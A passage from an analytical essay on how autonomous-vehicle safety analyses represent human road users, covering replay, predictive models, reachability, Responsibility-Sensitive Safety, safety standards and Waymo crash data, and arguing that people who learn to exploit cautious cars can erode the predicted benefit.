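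The study is much weaker evidence about what happens as people learn. Many people have encountered the cars regularly only since the study period ended, because Waymo tripled its annual trips in 2025. The results for individual cities show no clear sign that familiarity reduces the benefit. Phoenix, where the public has been able to ride since 2020, had the largest reduction, at 76%. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, where service began in 2022, and 71% in Los Angeles, where it began in 2023. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The cities differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, and a trend within each city would be more informative.

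Crash records also leave out forced stops that don't end in a collision. When a Waymo brakes in time for Rojas, nobody files a report, even if the passenger is thrown against the seat belt. Waymo could presumably count such stops from its cars' own recordings. According to Maxwell, Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed to advance. A 2023 study that the Times mentions found that self-driving cars were twice as likely as human drivers to be in rear-end collisions, as one might expect if they often brake abruptly. Waymo disputed this with its own data. Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't show whether people had forced the cars to stop.

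Collisions between other people are missing too. When a Waymo brakes for someone who has cut in, the driver behind it might swerve and hit a cyclist. Someone who has got used to stepping out in front of Waymos might step out in front of a human driver and be hit. Neither crash would count against Waymo. If the police recorded either one, it would add to the human drivers' total and make Waymo look slightly better.

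Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. At 4 crashes per million miles, that comes to nearly 900,000 crashes. On these figures, Waymo's cars had about 136 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the cars' presence had led to 136 extra crashes between other people, the whole benefit would have been cancelled, and nobody could have detected the extra crashes among nearly 900,000.

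## How do safety analyses represent people?

Engineers have to argue that a car is safe before it goes on the road, but a crash record takes years to build up. So they test the car, on paper or in software, against some representation of the people it will meet. They can use recordings of real traffic, predictions fitted to past behaviour, an imaginary opponent who does the worst thing possible, or agreed limits on what a reasonable person does. Their choice determines what they can promise about the car's safety. None of the four describes a driver like Rojas, who goes out of turn because of what the cars did in earlier encounters.

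### Replaying recorded traffic

The simplest way to put people into a simulation is to play back a log of real traffic, such as the clips that Waymo has published. Engineers remove the car that made the recording and put new software in its place. Everybody else then moves exactly as they did on the day. If *x*(*t*) is a pedestrian's position at time *t*, replay sets

*x*(*t*) = recorded *x*(*t*)

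and nothing the new software does appears on the right-hand side.

A clean result means that the new software would have avoided a collision if everyone had moved as in the recording. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper by researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, argues that this kind of recorded data can be enough to check a car's sensing. The paper concedes that a car's actions might change what its sensors see, but says developers can handle this by adding altered copies of the recordings, a technique called data augmentation. Driving decisions are different because their results depend on how other people respond. The paper notes that this is why learners take their driving test on real roads and not on a closed track.

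Replay can mislead in both directions. Suppose the new software slows by 4 metres per second every second where the original car kept going, and another car was following 10 metres behind at the same speed. The recorded driver does not react, so he hits the simulated car after about 2.2 seconds. A real driver would probably have braked. Now suppose a recorded pedestrian waited at the kerb because the original car didn't slow down. She still waits when the new software slows down, although a real pedestrian might have taken the chance to cross. Replay therefore leaves out the response that makes a cautious car exploitable, even within a single encounter.

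### Predicting people from past behaviour

A predictive model lets simulated people respond. Engineers fit it to records of what people did, and it gives a probability *p*(*b* | *x*) that a person will do *b* in situation *x*, which might include everyone's position and speed. The car can then choose an action *a* that keeps the total chance of a crash below some limit:

sum over all *b* of *p*(*b* | *x*) × P(crash | *x*, *a*, *b*) < limit

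For example, suppose a car must keep the chance of a crash to at most 1 in 10,000 and, according to the records, a pedestrian at the kerb steps out 3% of the time. If the car would hit one in 100 of those who step out when it keeps its speed, the chance of a crash is 0.03 × 0.01, or 3 in 10,000, which is too high. If slowing down reduces the chance of hitting someone who steps out to one in 1,000, the chance of a crash falls to 3 in 100,000, so the car slows down.

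These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the kind of guarantee involved. It covers the average over many encounters, and it holds only while people keep stepping out about 3% of the time. Such a model can respond to the car from moment to moment and still be a static human model, because the rule that produces the response never changes with experience. A pedestrian who has seen a hundred of these cars slow down is assigned the same 3% chance of stepping out as one who has seen none.

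Such a model is also hard to check for rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software almost perfectly. Engineers then change the software, and once in 100 million times the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include that confusion, since the old version never caused it. So the engineers can't assume that a simulator validated for one way of driving will be accurate for another.

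Developers could do without a model of people and drive the car among real people until they have enough evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate how long that would take. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. If the public wants driverless cars to be a thousand times safer, developers would have to show a rate of one per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, that means driving about 30 billion miles. Even then, a car with exactly that rate would have a better than one-in-three chance of finishing the test without a fatal accident, which could make it look as if it never has any. A pedestrian could come to trust a car too much after 499 safe encounters for the same reason. Developers would also have to start the test again after any change to the planning software.

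Some analysts combine past data with an exhaustive search. Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a convoy in which cruise control kept each vehicle at a distance from the one in front. They took reaction times from tables in published experiments. No experiment had measured how tiredness, terrain and the type of controls combine, so they wrote several candidate formulas and had a program called a model checker try them all. If the checker finds a sequence of events that breaks the safety rule, the design is unsafe as modelled, but if it finds none, the design is safe only for the number of steps it searched.

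Shaikh and Krishnan analysed a military convoy but used data on tiredness from ordinary driving because they had nothing better. They did not validate their model of the driver, and they suggest viewing it as a record of their assumptions about people, which is a sensible way to read any fitted model.

### Preparing for the worst

An analyst can avoid estimating probabilities by asking what would happen if the other person did the most dangerous thing possible. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this by treating the encounter as a game between the machine and a bounded disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the method, uses the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, but the method works equally well for a car and a person.

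Let *x* be the state of the encounter, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. It changes according to an equation of motion,

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*)

where *a* is what the machine does and *b* is what the person does, each within fixed limits. Let *g*(*x*) be the distance to a collision, so that zero or less means a crash. The value function is

*V*(*x*) = min over *b*, max over *a*, of the smallest *g* reached within the time horizon

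The machine chooses *a* to maximize the smallest distance, and the disturbance chooses *b* to minimize it. The safe set contains every state where *V*(*x*) is above zero, meaning the machine can avoid a crash whatever the person does within the limits. The person can cause a crash from any other state, however well the machine drives.

A computer finds *V* by working backwards from the end of the time horizon, where it equals *g*, much as the players of sequential chicken worked backwards from the crossing. In the basic version, which considers only the distance at the end of the horizon, the equation is

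∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *a*, min over *b*, of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*) = 0

The last term is the rate at which the value changes as the cars move, assuming the machine makes its best choice against the worst reply. A similar equation covers collisions at any time before the end. Solving it also gives the action the machine should take in each state.

A simple case with two cars can be solved by hand. Both travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a human driver in front and the machine behind. The human can brake at up to 8 metres per second every second and the machine at up to 4, and the machine reacts instantly. In the worst case, the human brakes as hard as possible until she stops, which takes 15²/(2 × 8), or about 14.1 metres. The machine needs 15²/(2 × 4), or about 28.1 metres. The value is therefore the gap between the cars minus 14.1 metres. If the gap is 20 metres, the machine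 can stop 5.9 metres short of her, but if it is 10 metres, she can make the machine hit her.

This is the strongest guarantee of the four because it doesn't depend on any estimate of how people usually behave. The mathematics lets the disturbance respond to the machine's action at every instant. Bansal and colleagues explain that the disturbance need not actually observe the machine, because the analysis prepares for the worst thing that could happen given the action the machine has chosen. The guarantee therefore covers some kinds of learning. A driver who has spent a year studying Waymos can do nothing worse, provided she stays within the limits. But the analysis contains no probabilities, so it doesn't estimate how often she will force the machine to brake.

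It also takes a lot of computation. If a computer divides each variable into 100 steps, it needs a grid of 10,000 points to describe two cars by their gap and relative speed. A third car adds another gap and another relative speed, which increases the grid to 100 million points.

### When nothing is safe

A third car can also leave the machine with no safe state. In a short work-in-progress paper, *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) modeled an automated car between two human drivers. The humans could choose any acceleration between −1.5 and 1.5, and the automated car any between −2 and 2. When both humans could act as opponents, the safe set was empty.

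The space between the two human drivers depends only on them. If the one in front brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared while the one behind accelerates at the same rate, 50 metres of free space disappears in under six seconds, and the car in the middle cannot prevent this. A method that therefore declares every state unsafe is not much help to anyone designing a car, because real drivers almost never do this to each other.

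Bahati and colleagues therefore took away most of the rear driver's freedom. They replaced his free choice of acceleration with a car-following model, a formula that traffic researchers use to describe how one driver responds to the car ahead:

acceleration = *A* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *A* is the driver's maximum acceleration, *v* his speed, *v*₀ the speed he would like to drive and *s* the gap in front of him. The gap he wants, *s*\*, grows with his speed and with how fast he is closing in. The disturbance could now choose only the driver's reaction time, which in this formula sets how many seconds of distance he likes to keep. With this change, the analysis found states from which the automated car could stay safe.

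An example with invented values shows how much the formula rules out. Suppose the rear driver is travelling at 15 metres per second, wants to travel at 20, and is 5 metres behind the automated car and closing at 2 metres per second. As a free disturbance, he could do anything from braking at 1.5 metres per second squared to accelerating at the same rate. If he follows the formula instead, with 1.5 for both his maximum acceleration and his braking, his only possible action in this situation is to brake as hard as the limits permit. This is true even with a reaction time of zero, which makes him the most careless driver the formula allows, because he still wants a gap of 10 metres and has only 5. A longer reaction time would only make him want a bigger gap.

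The analysis finds safe states because it no longer considers a driver who speeds up when he is already too close. Bahati and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes fail to capture what people do and that its accuracy will vary with the driver and the circumstances. The formula also describes how people follow other cars in general. If some drivers follow automated cars more closely because they trust the brakes, the analysis may have left out drivers it needed to consider.

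### Agreeing on what is reasonable

Another way to avoid an empty safe set is to decide which dangerous actions the machine is not responsible for. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic (2018)* describes a version of reachability analysis that computes where other people could go, excluding behaviour for which they alone would be to blame.

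Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of rules of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based it on the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car that follows RSS must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way from someone who hasn't given it. It must be careful where visibility is limited. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so, even when somebody else is at fault.

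The rule about the car in front comes with a formula for the safe following distance:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*f²/(2*B*)

The rear car travels at *v*ᵣ and the front car at *v*f. During the response time *ρ*, the rear car might accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

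For example, two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 8.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during the response time | 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 7.75 |
| Rear car braking from 16 m/s | 16²/(2 × 4) | 32.00 |
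| Front car braking from 15 m/s, subtracted | 15²/(2 × 8) | −14.06 |
| Safe distance | | 25.69 |

The rear car needs to stay about 25.7 metres back, or 1.7 seconds at that speed. The hand-worked case above gave 14.1 metres for the same speeds and brakes. The other 11.6 metres allow for half a second in which the rear car has not yet responded and may be speeding up.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than *a* until the response time is over, after which it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front. Each dangerous period begins with enough distance to avoid a collision by braking and ends with the car at a safe distance or stopped, so the same argument applies to the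 next period. *Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* has since used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that there are no collisions in the direction of travel.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*. Suppose it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, and the rear car has left exactly 25.7 metres and responds as slowly as the rules allow. The rear car is then 2.8 metres too close and hits the front car at about 17 km/h. Allowing for 10 m/s², the limit in the German regulation, would raise the safe distance to 28.5 metres. To allow for braking of any strength, the rear car would have to assume the front car could stop instantly, and stay 39.75 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider that too defensive for normal traffic and want regulators to choose the limits.

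RSS is therefore meant to ensure that the machine never causes an accident, although other people may still crash into it. If everybody followed the rules and stayed within the limits, there would be no accidents. *Algorithmic Ethics (2021)* describes RSS's boundary between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Engineers can prove that a car obeys the rules, but they have to learn from people where the boundary lies, and it may change.

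RSS was partly a response to overcautious cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a car should change lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. An RSS car can therefore merge more assertively. RSS would help much less at Rojas's stop sign. She takes the right of way without being given it, so an accident would be her fault. But the car must still avoid her if it can, so she still goes first.

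IEEE 2846, the standard on reasonably foreseeable behaviour, gives developers a minimum set of assumptions about other road users for each type of scenario, whatever model the developers use. The 2022 edition remains the base standard, and IEEE has completed an amendment dated 2025. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it states that following it does not guarantee a safe system.

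The later guidance on choosing values, IEEE 3321-2024, also covers how to update these assumptions as a scenario unfolds. For example, a developer might assume something different about a pedestrian once she has stepped off the kerb. These updates happen within seconds, but if people in a city begin to step out more boldly over several months, the developer has to notice the change and choose new limits.

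### What the standards ask about misuse

The current edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers reasonably foreseeable misuse "by the user or by other road participants", so an analyst can't leave Rojas out merely because she is in another car. The corresponding line in the 2021 draft mentioned misuse without specifying whose. The 2022 edition's replacement was still a working draft in July 2026.

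The standard does exclude deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. The 2021 draft's example is a fake hand that fools a sensor on the steering wheel. A Tesla driver who nudges the wheel with his knee comes close to this. Rojas also acts deliberately, but a Waymo is supposed to stop for someone who goes out of turn, so it is hard to say that she violates its intended use. The man who jumped out from behind a lamppost is harder to classify. An analyst who classed him as an abuser could leave out the hard stops he caused, even though passengers would still feel them.

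The 2022 edition also added a clause on what to observe after customers start using the system, and how to evaluate and resolve problems. ISO gives monitoring incidents in the field as an example. A manufacturer could use this process to track whether people force its cars to stop more often from month to month. If it monitored only incidents, it would miss the forced stops that didn't lead to one.

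UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its latest edition is the third, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), and its scope includes interactions with people who are not operating the vehicle. Developers must present a safety case, as the new UN rules also require. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) contrasts this approach with traditional UL standards. A safety case gives developers more freedom than a fixed list of tests, and they can include evidence about how people adapt if they think to look for it.

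The third edition added requirements for the safety case after an incident. In a presentation reported by UL Standards & Engagement, the safety engineer Philip Koopman explained the standard's approach using the example of a safety case for avoiding pedestrians. The car drives round the people it detects, and stops if it can't. That is a good answer for each individual pedestrian, but it also makes the car conflict-avoidant, and the safety case would need further evidence about how often pedestrians will make it stop.

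Stopping can cause harm. Koopman and Widen (2024) propose new definitions for use with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, partly because robotaxis in San Francisco had interfered with emergency crews. A car that stops to avoid a crash in a situation it can't handle may block a fire engine, which increases the risk to whoever is waiting for it. A car that people have forced to stop could cause the same kind of harm, and an analysis that counted only the car's own collisions would not include it.

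## What goes wrong when people adapt and the analysis does not?

How adaptation affects a safety analysis depends on the kind of result the analysis gives. Suppose analysts proved that a machine can avoid hitting anyone, whatever people do within fixed physical limits. People who learn the machine's habits can't invalidate the proof, but they can stop the machine from making progress. If analysts set tighter limits because people had behaved well in the past, people can start to exceed them. If analysts calculated a risk from past frequencies, the actual risk can rise even though the machine drives exactly as before.

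### Safe but stuck

A delivery robot might be forbidden to enter any spot that somebody could reach in the next three seconds. If people can walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction, each person blocks a circle with a radius of 4.5 metres. People standing six metres apart in a grid then block the whole floor between them. Even people who know the robot well can't make it drive into them, but anyone can hold it in place by standing near it.

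This is the freezing robot problem again. Trautman and Krause (2010) explain in *Unfreezing the robot* that once the surroundings become complex enough, the planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless manoeuvres, although a way through usually exists.

One cause is what *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls an uncertainty explosion. The further ahead the robot predicts, the larger the area where each person might be, until these areas together block every route. Engineers therefore tried to predict each person more precisely, but Trautman and Krause found that this does not solve the problem. Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder. Even if the robot knows exactly where each of them is heading, their paths leave no gap. A person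 coming the other way would keep walking and expect them to make room. The robot plans as if they won't, so it has to go all the way round them or stop.

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. In simplified form,

P(all paths together) ∝ P(robot's path) × P(people's paths) × *C*

where *C* is close to zero if the robot and a person would collide and close to one if they would stay well apart. The software looks for the most probable combination of paths, and the robot follows its own part. In the best combination, both sides often bend a little.

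Trautman tested a cooperative robot in 488 runs during busy periods in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, it did about as well as a robot that a person steered by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, so excessive caution can be dangerous as well as slow.

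The remedy relies on people making room, as nearly everyone did for the oncoming pods in Greenwich. Diners who have learned that a robot always stops have less reason to step aside for it. The robot must then stop or risk bumping into someone it predicted would move. The dining-hall study lasted six months, so some diners probably met the robot often, but its main comparisons are between planners, not between early and late encounters.

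*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that relies less on people's goodwill. It predicts where the crowd could trap it and steers around that area. The paper reports that this cut freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. But the robot is still giving way to people, and it needs room to go around them, which a car in a single lane often doesn't have.

### What stopping costs

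A stopped car can block ordinary traffic as well as emergency crews. When a power cut in December 2025 put out San Francisco's traffic lights, clusters of Waymos sat motionless at intersections, Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. The cars were treating each junction as a four-way stop, the standard procedure. Nobody was exploiting them, but people who repeatedly cut in front of the cars could cause a similar blockage. Passengers can suffer too, as Doug Fulop did when his Waymo would not drive away while an attacker stood close to it.

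A car that stops where other drivers don't expect it to may also get hit from behind. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, examined automated test cars in California from 2014 to 2020. Other vehicles hit them from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers in a study that recorded people in their own cars. Much of the difference may come from where the test cars drove. In business and industrial areas, the rate for human drivers was 7.6, compared with 10.4 for Waymo's cars in Mountain View, and the margins of error overlapped. The test cars were more often stationary than moving when they were hit, so Goodall suspects that the cause is where and when they stop at junctions, more than harsh braking.

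Newer figures are better for driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind IIHS's crash comparison, found that other vehicles ran into the back of driverless Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven vehicles. The estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its margin of error runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

In Waymo's own figures up to December 2025, injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another were 44% below the human benchmark, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below it. Waymo counted 57 of these rear-end crashes, nearly half of its injury crashes. People forcing the cars to stop could explain the much smaller improvement in rear-end crashes, but so could the fact that a careful car can do little about the driver behind it.

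### Limits that people can cross

True worst-case limits hinder progress so much that analysts often narrow them with data or a formula, as Bahati and colleagues did for the driver behind their automated car. The narrower limits hold only while people keep behaving as they did before. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* that models of drivers learned in traffic without automated cars may not be valid once drivers meet such cars. They give this as a reason for their own method but do not test it.

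Safety tests of robots can be badly misleading when they model people as too obliging. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) tested a navigation method that had caused no collisions in a crowd simulator and found it unsafe in 17% of runs with recordings of a real crowd. They blame the simulated people, who got out of the robot's way too readily. The people in the real crowd had not learned to exploit cautious robots, so adaptation could widen the gap between simulated and real results.

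In the extreme case, a driver cuts in front of an automated car and immediately brakes as hard as possible. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), both brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the automated car takes half a second to respond. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they are braking, so the gap only has to cover the distance the automated car travels before it responds, which is 15 × 0.5, or 7.5 metres.

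Suppose analysts conclude from past traffic that drivers who cut in always leave at least 7.5 metres. On that assumption, they can prove that the automated car will never hit one of these drivers. But if a driver who trusts the car's brakes leaves only 5 metres and then has to brake hard, the car hits her at about 14 km/h. Its brakes and software worked as designed, and the only error in the proof is the assumption about how much room drivers leave.

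The median gap that Alhuraish and colleagues found in front of Waymos was only eight centimetres above the limit in this example. But a driver who cuts in 2 metres per second faster travels 4 metres further before she stops, so a gap of 3.5 metres would be enough. The median alone therefore doesn't show that people had begun to make dangerous cut-ins.

Most cut-ins only delay the automated car. The safe following distance worked out earlier for this speed, with gentler braking, was 25.7 metres. If somebody cuts in and leaves only 7.6 metres, the car has to fall back by about 18 metres, which delays it by 1.2 seconds. Driving 2 metres per second slower than the traffic, it needs nine seconds to restore the gap, which is then large enough for another driver to cut in. If someone took the gap every nine seconds, the car would travel at 13 metres per second instead of 15. It would lose far more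 time at a junction, where each person who pushes in can keep it waiting at a standstill.

### When exposure changes

A forecast based on frequencies goes wrong even if people only do a familiar thing more often. The numbers in the following example are invented.

On a street with human drivers, someone steps out in front of an approaching car once in every 10,000 crossings. Human drivers hit one in 100 of these people, so there is one collision per million crossings. A driverless car hits only one in 10,000 of the people who step out. An analyst who assumes that people will step out as often as before forecasts one collision per 100 million crossings, a hundredfold improvement.

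| | Step-outs | Collisions per step-out | Collisions | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 in 10,000 crossings | 1 in 100 | 1 per million crossings | – |
| Driverless cars, static forecast | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 100 million | 100-fold |
| Step-outs rise 20-fold | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 5 million | 5-fold |
| Step-outs rise 100-fold | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per million | None |

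With 20 times as many step-outs, the street still has 80% fewer collisions than with human drivers. The analyst expected 99% fewer, so the extra step-outs cancel only about 19% of the expected reduction. Yet collisions are 20 times as common as forecast. A city deciding whether to allow the cars might be content with this result, but an engineer who promised a particular collision rate has missed it badly.

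Hard stops also increase. The car now brakes for someone once in 500 crossings instead of once in 10,000, and its passengers feel every stop.

### Stepping out later

So far the car has failed equally often however many people step out. But people who rely on a car to stop may also step out closer to it, and then the failure rate rises too. A car's stopping distance is

*d* = *vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*)

where *v* is its speed, *ρ* its response time and *b* its braking. With a response time of half a second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs 7.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 17.9 metres from 30 mph. Better software can shorten the response, but the second term depends on the tyres and the road.

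Suppose the car in the example always stops for people who step out beyond this distance and always hits those who step out within it. Its failure rate of one in 10,000 then means that one step-out in 10,000 happens too close. If people start stepping out closer to the car, until one step-out in 2,000 is too close, the failure rate rises fivefold with the same software. Combined with a 20-fold rise in step-outs, this returns the collision rate to one per million crossings and cancels the whole benefit. In general, the improvement is 100 divided by the product of the two increases.

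A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how this limit works on a real street. The fullest official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car that was queuing at a stop sign near her school. She crossed quickly mid-block, between that car and a large SUV ahead of it. An empty Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries. Nothing in the account suggests that she was exploiting the car's caution by relying on it to stop.

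Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company's crash report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces, also lists 6 mph. The NTSB confirms the braking and the initial speed but gives no speed at impact. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops from 6 mph in less than half a metre, so the Waymo came very close to stopping in time.

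Waymo also says that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If both brake equally hard, that driver starts to brake about a quarter of a second later than the Waymo did, so the car's advantage in this comparison comes from responding faster. The comparison leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school.

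*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, opens an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the drop in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6, as the car did before it hit the child, takes 17² − 6², or 253 units, while stopping completely from 15 mph takes 15², or 225. By this rough calculation, a car that began to brake at the same place at 15 mph would have stopped just short of the child. NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

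A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car to save time chooses how far away the car is, unlike a child who runs out from behind an SUV. The later the pedestrian steps out, the closer that distance gets to the one at which the girl in Santa Monica ran out and was hit by the Waymo.

### Harm outside the machine's own record

A forced stop can lead to a crash between other people that does not count against the machine. When Waymo compares itself with human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. This makes the comparison fairer, because police data also leave out human drivers whose cars nothing touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* mentions one such crash, in which a vehicle hit another that was two places behind a Waymo. The article doesn't say whether anyone had forced the Waymo to stop.

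Even when another car hits the machine, the crash record may not show why. Teoh and colleagues classified a crash as involving a pedestrian only if a vehicle touched the pedestrian. If a Waymo brakes for someone who has stepped into the road and the driver behind runs into it, they count a rear-end crash. The rule is sensible for matching police records, but an analyst who looked for the effects of jaywalking among the pedestrian crashes would miss this crash.

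Crashes that don't involve the machine also add to the human drivers' total. To see how much difference this could make, suppose that one crossing in ten in the invented example involves a driverless car, and that people step out in front of those cars 20 times as often as they used to. Suppose the habit also carries over to human drivers, so that people step out in front of them twice as often.

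Human drivers now have two collisions per million crossings, and the driverless cars have 0.2. The rate for the whole street is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.82 per million, 82% higher than before the driverless cars arrived. Yet the driverless cars appear ten times as safe as human drivers, when without the carry-over they would have appeared only five times as safe. The carry-over is an assumption, so the example shows only what a comparison could miss.

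### In defence of the fixed assumption

One good reason to go on treating people as fixed is that others can check the result. Anyone can redo the multiplication in the table and dispute a number in it. If the analysis included learning, a reviewer would also have to judge how fast people learn, when they stop and how much they copy each other, with few measurements from real streets to go on. A developer could choose values that made almost any product look safe.

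Conservative limits also cover much adaptation, because a worst-case proof holds no matter how often people do the worst it allows. An analyst who worries about bolder drivers can widen the limit, and everybody can see the resulting loss of speed.

Past experience supports this view too, since riskier behaviour has usually offset less than half of a safety measure's benefit. If that held in the invented example, step-outs could rise about fiftyfold and the street would still have roughly half as many collisions as with human drivers.

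Over 170.7 million driverless miles up to the end of 2025, Waymo counts 5 crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, compared with the 66 predicted by its benchmark for human drivers. This is the company's own analysis, although it uses crash reports that outsiders can look up. The data include 2025, when many more people got to know the cars, so whatever those people learned had not come close to cancelling out the safety benefit.

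These figures don't show how much people had adapted. Five crashes instead of 66 is a 13-fold improvement. The cars could be 13 times as safe, with nobody behaving differently around them. Or they could be 100 times as safe around people who had not changed, but people now step out nearly eight times as often. Both explanations fit today's crash record, but they lead to different forecasts for a city where people are still learning.

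I think the defence justifies keeping static analysis. It is less convincing as a reason to publish a single forecast, because an analyst can use the same arithmetic to work out how much change the benefit would survive. In the example, the driverless cars stay safer than human drivers until the increase in step-outs, multiplied by the increase in the failure rate, reaches 100. Calculating that limit doesn't require a theory of learning, but someone has to keep recording how often people step out and how close to the car, even when it stops in time.

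## How can an analysis include people who learn?

To predict how much people will change, an analyst needs a model in which the machine's behaviour affects what people do. Researchers have built such models for timescales from the next few seconds of a lane change to many software releases across a population.

### Drivers who respond to the next move

Most planning software for automated cars predicts where other drivers will go and keeps out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that this makes the cars defensive and hard to read, because a car's own movements affect what the drivers around it do. Their planner takes that effect into account. It assumes that a driver makes the best available reply to whatever the car does next:

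reply(*a*) = the action *b* that maximises *H*(*x*, *a*, *b*)

car's choice = the action *a* that maximises *C*(*x*, *a*, reply(*a*))

Here *x* is the traffic situation, *a* is what the car does and *b* is what the driver does. *H* scores how much the driver likes the result, and *C* does the same for the car. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes *H* as a weighted sum of features that the researchers picked by hand, such as the distances to other cars and to the edge of the road. They estimated the weights by applying inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain what people did, to people's driving in a simulator.

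Sadigh and colleagues built a planner for self-driving cars that takes into account how drivers will respond to the car. It merged in front of a driver in the next lane because it predicted that she would brake, whereas a planner that treats her as a moving obstacle merges behind her. It also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. The software found these manoeuvres by searching for the best result, without anyone programming them. The user study suggested that they had much the intended effect on real people.

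In a later version, described in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car also estimates how a particular driver behaves by probing her style and attention. For instance, it inches forward at an intersection to see what she does. If she seems distracted, the car does not merge in front of her. The full game between car and driver takes too long to solve while driving, so *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) uses the value of a longer-term strategic game to guide the car's moment-to-moment decisions.

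The driver in these models can respond, and the software can revise its estimate of her. But these are still static human models, because her goals and her beliefs about the car stay the same from one encounter to the next.

Who moves first also matters. Sadigh treats the encounter as a leader-follower game, in which the car commits to a move and the driver then chooses the best response. At Rojas's stop sign, the driver leads, and a planner that assumes the car leads would predict that she waits.

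### Walkers who depart from the forecast

Even a planner with a poor model of people can notice when someone stops behaving as the model predicts. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, designed a method for this and tested it on a small quadcopter flying through a room where somebody is walking. Their model gives each possible step *b* a score *Q*, which is higher the less distance the person has to walk in total to reach her goal. The Boltzmann formula turns the scores into probabilities:

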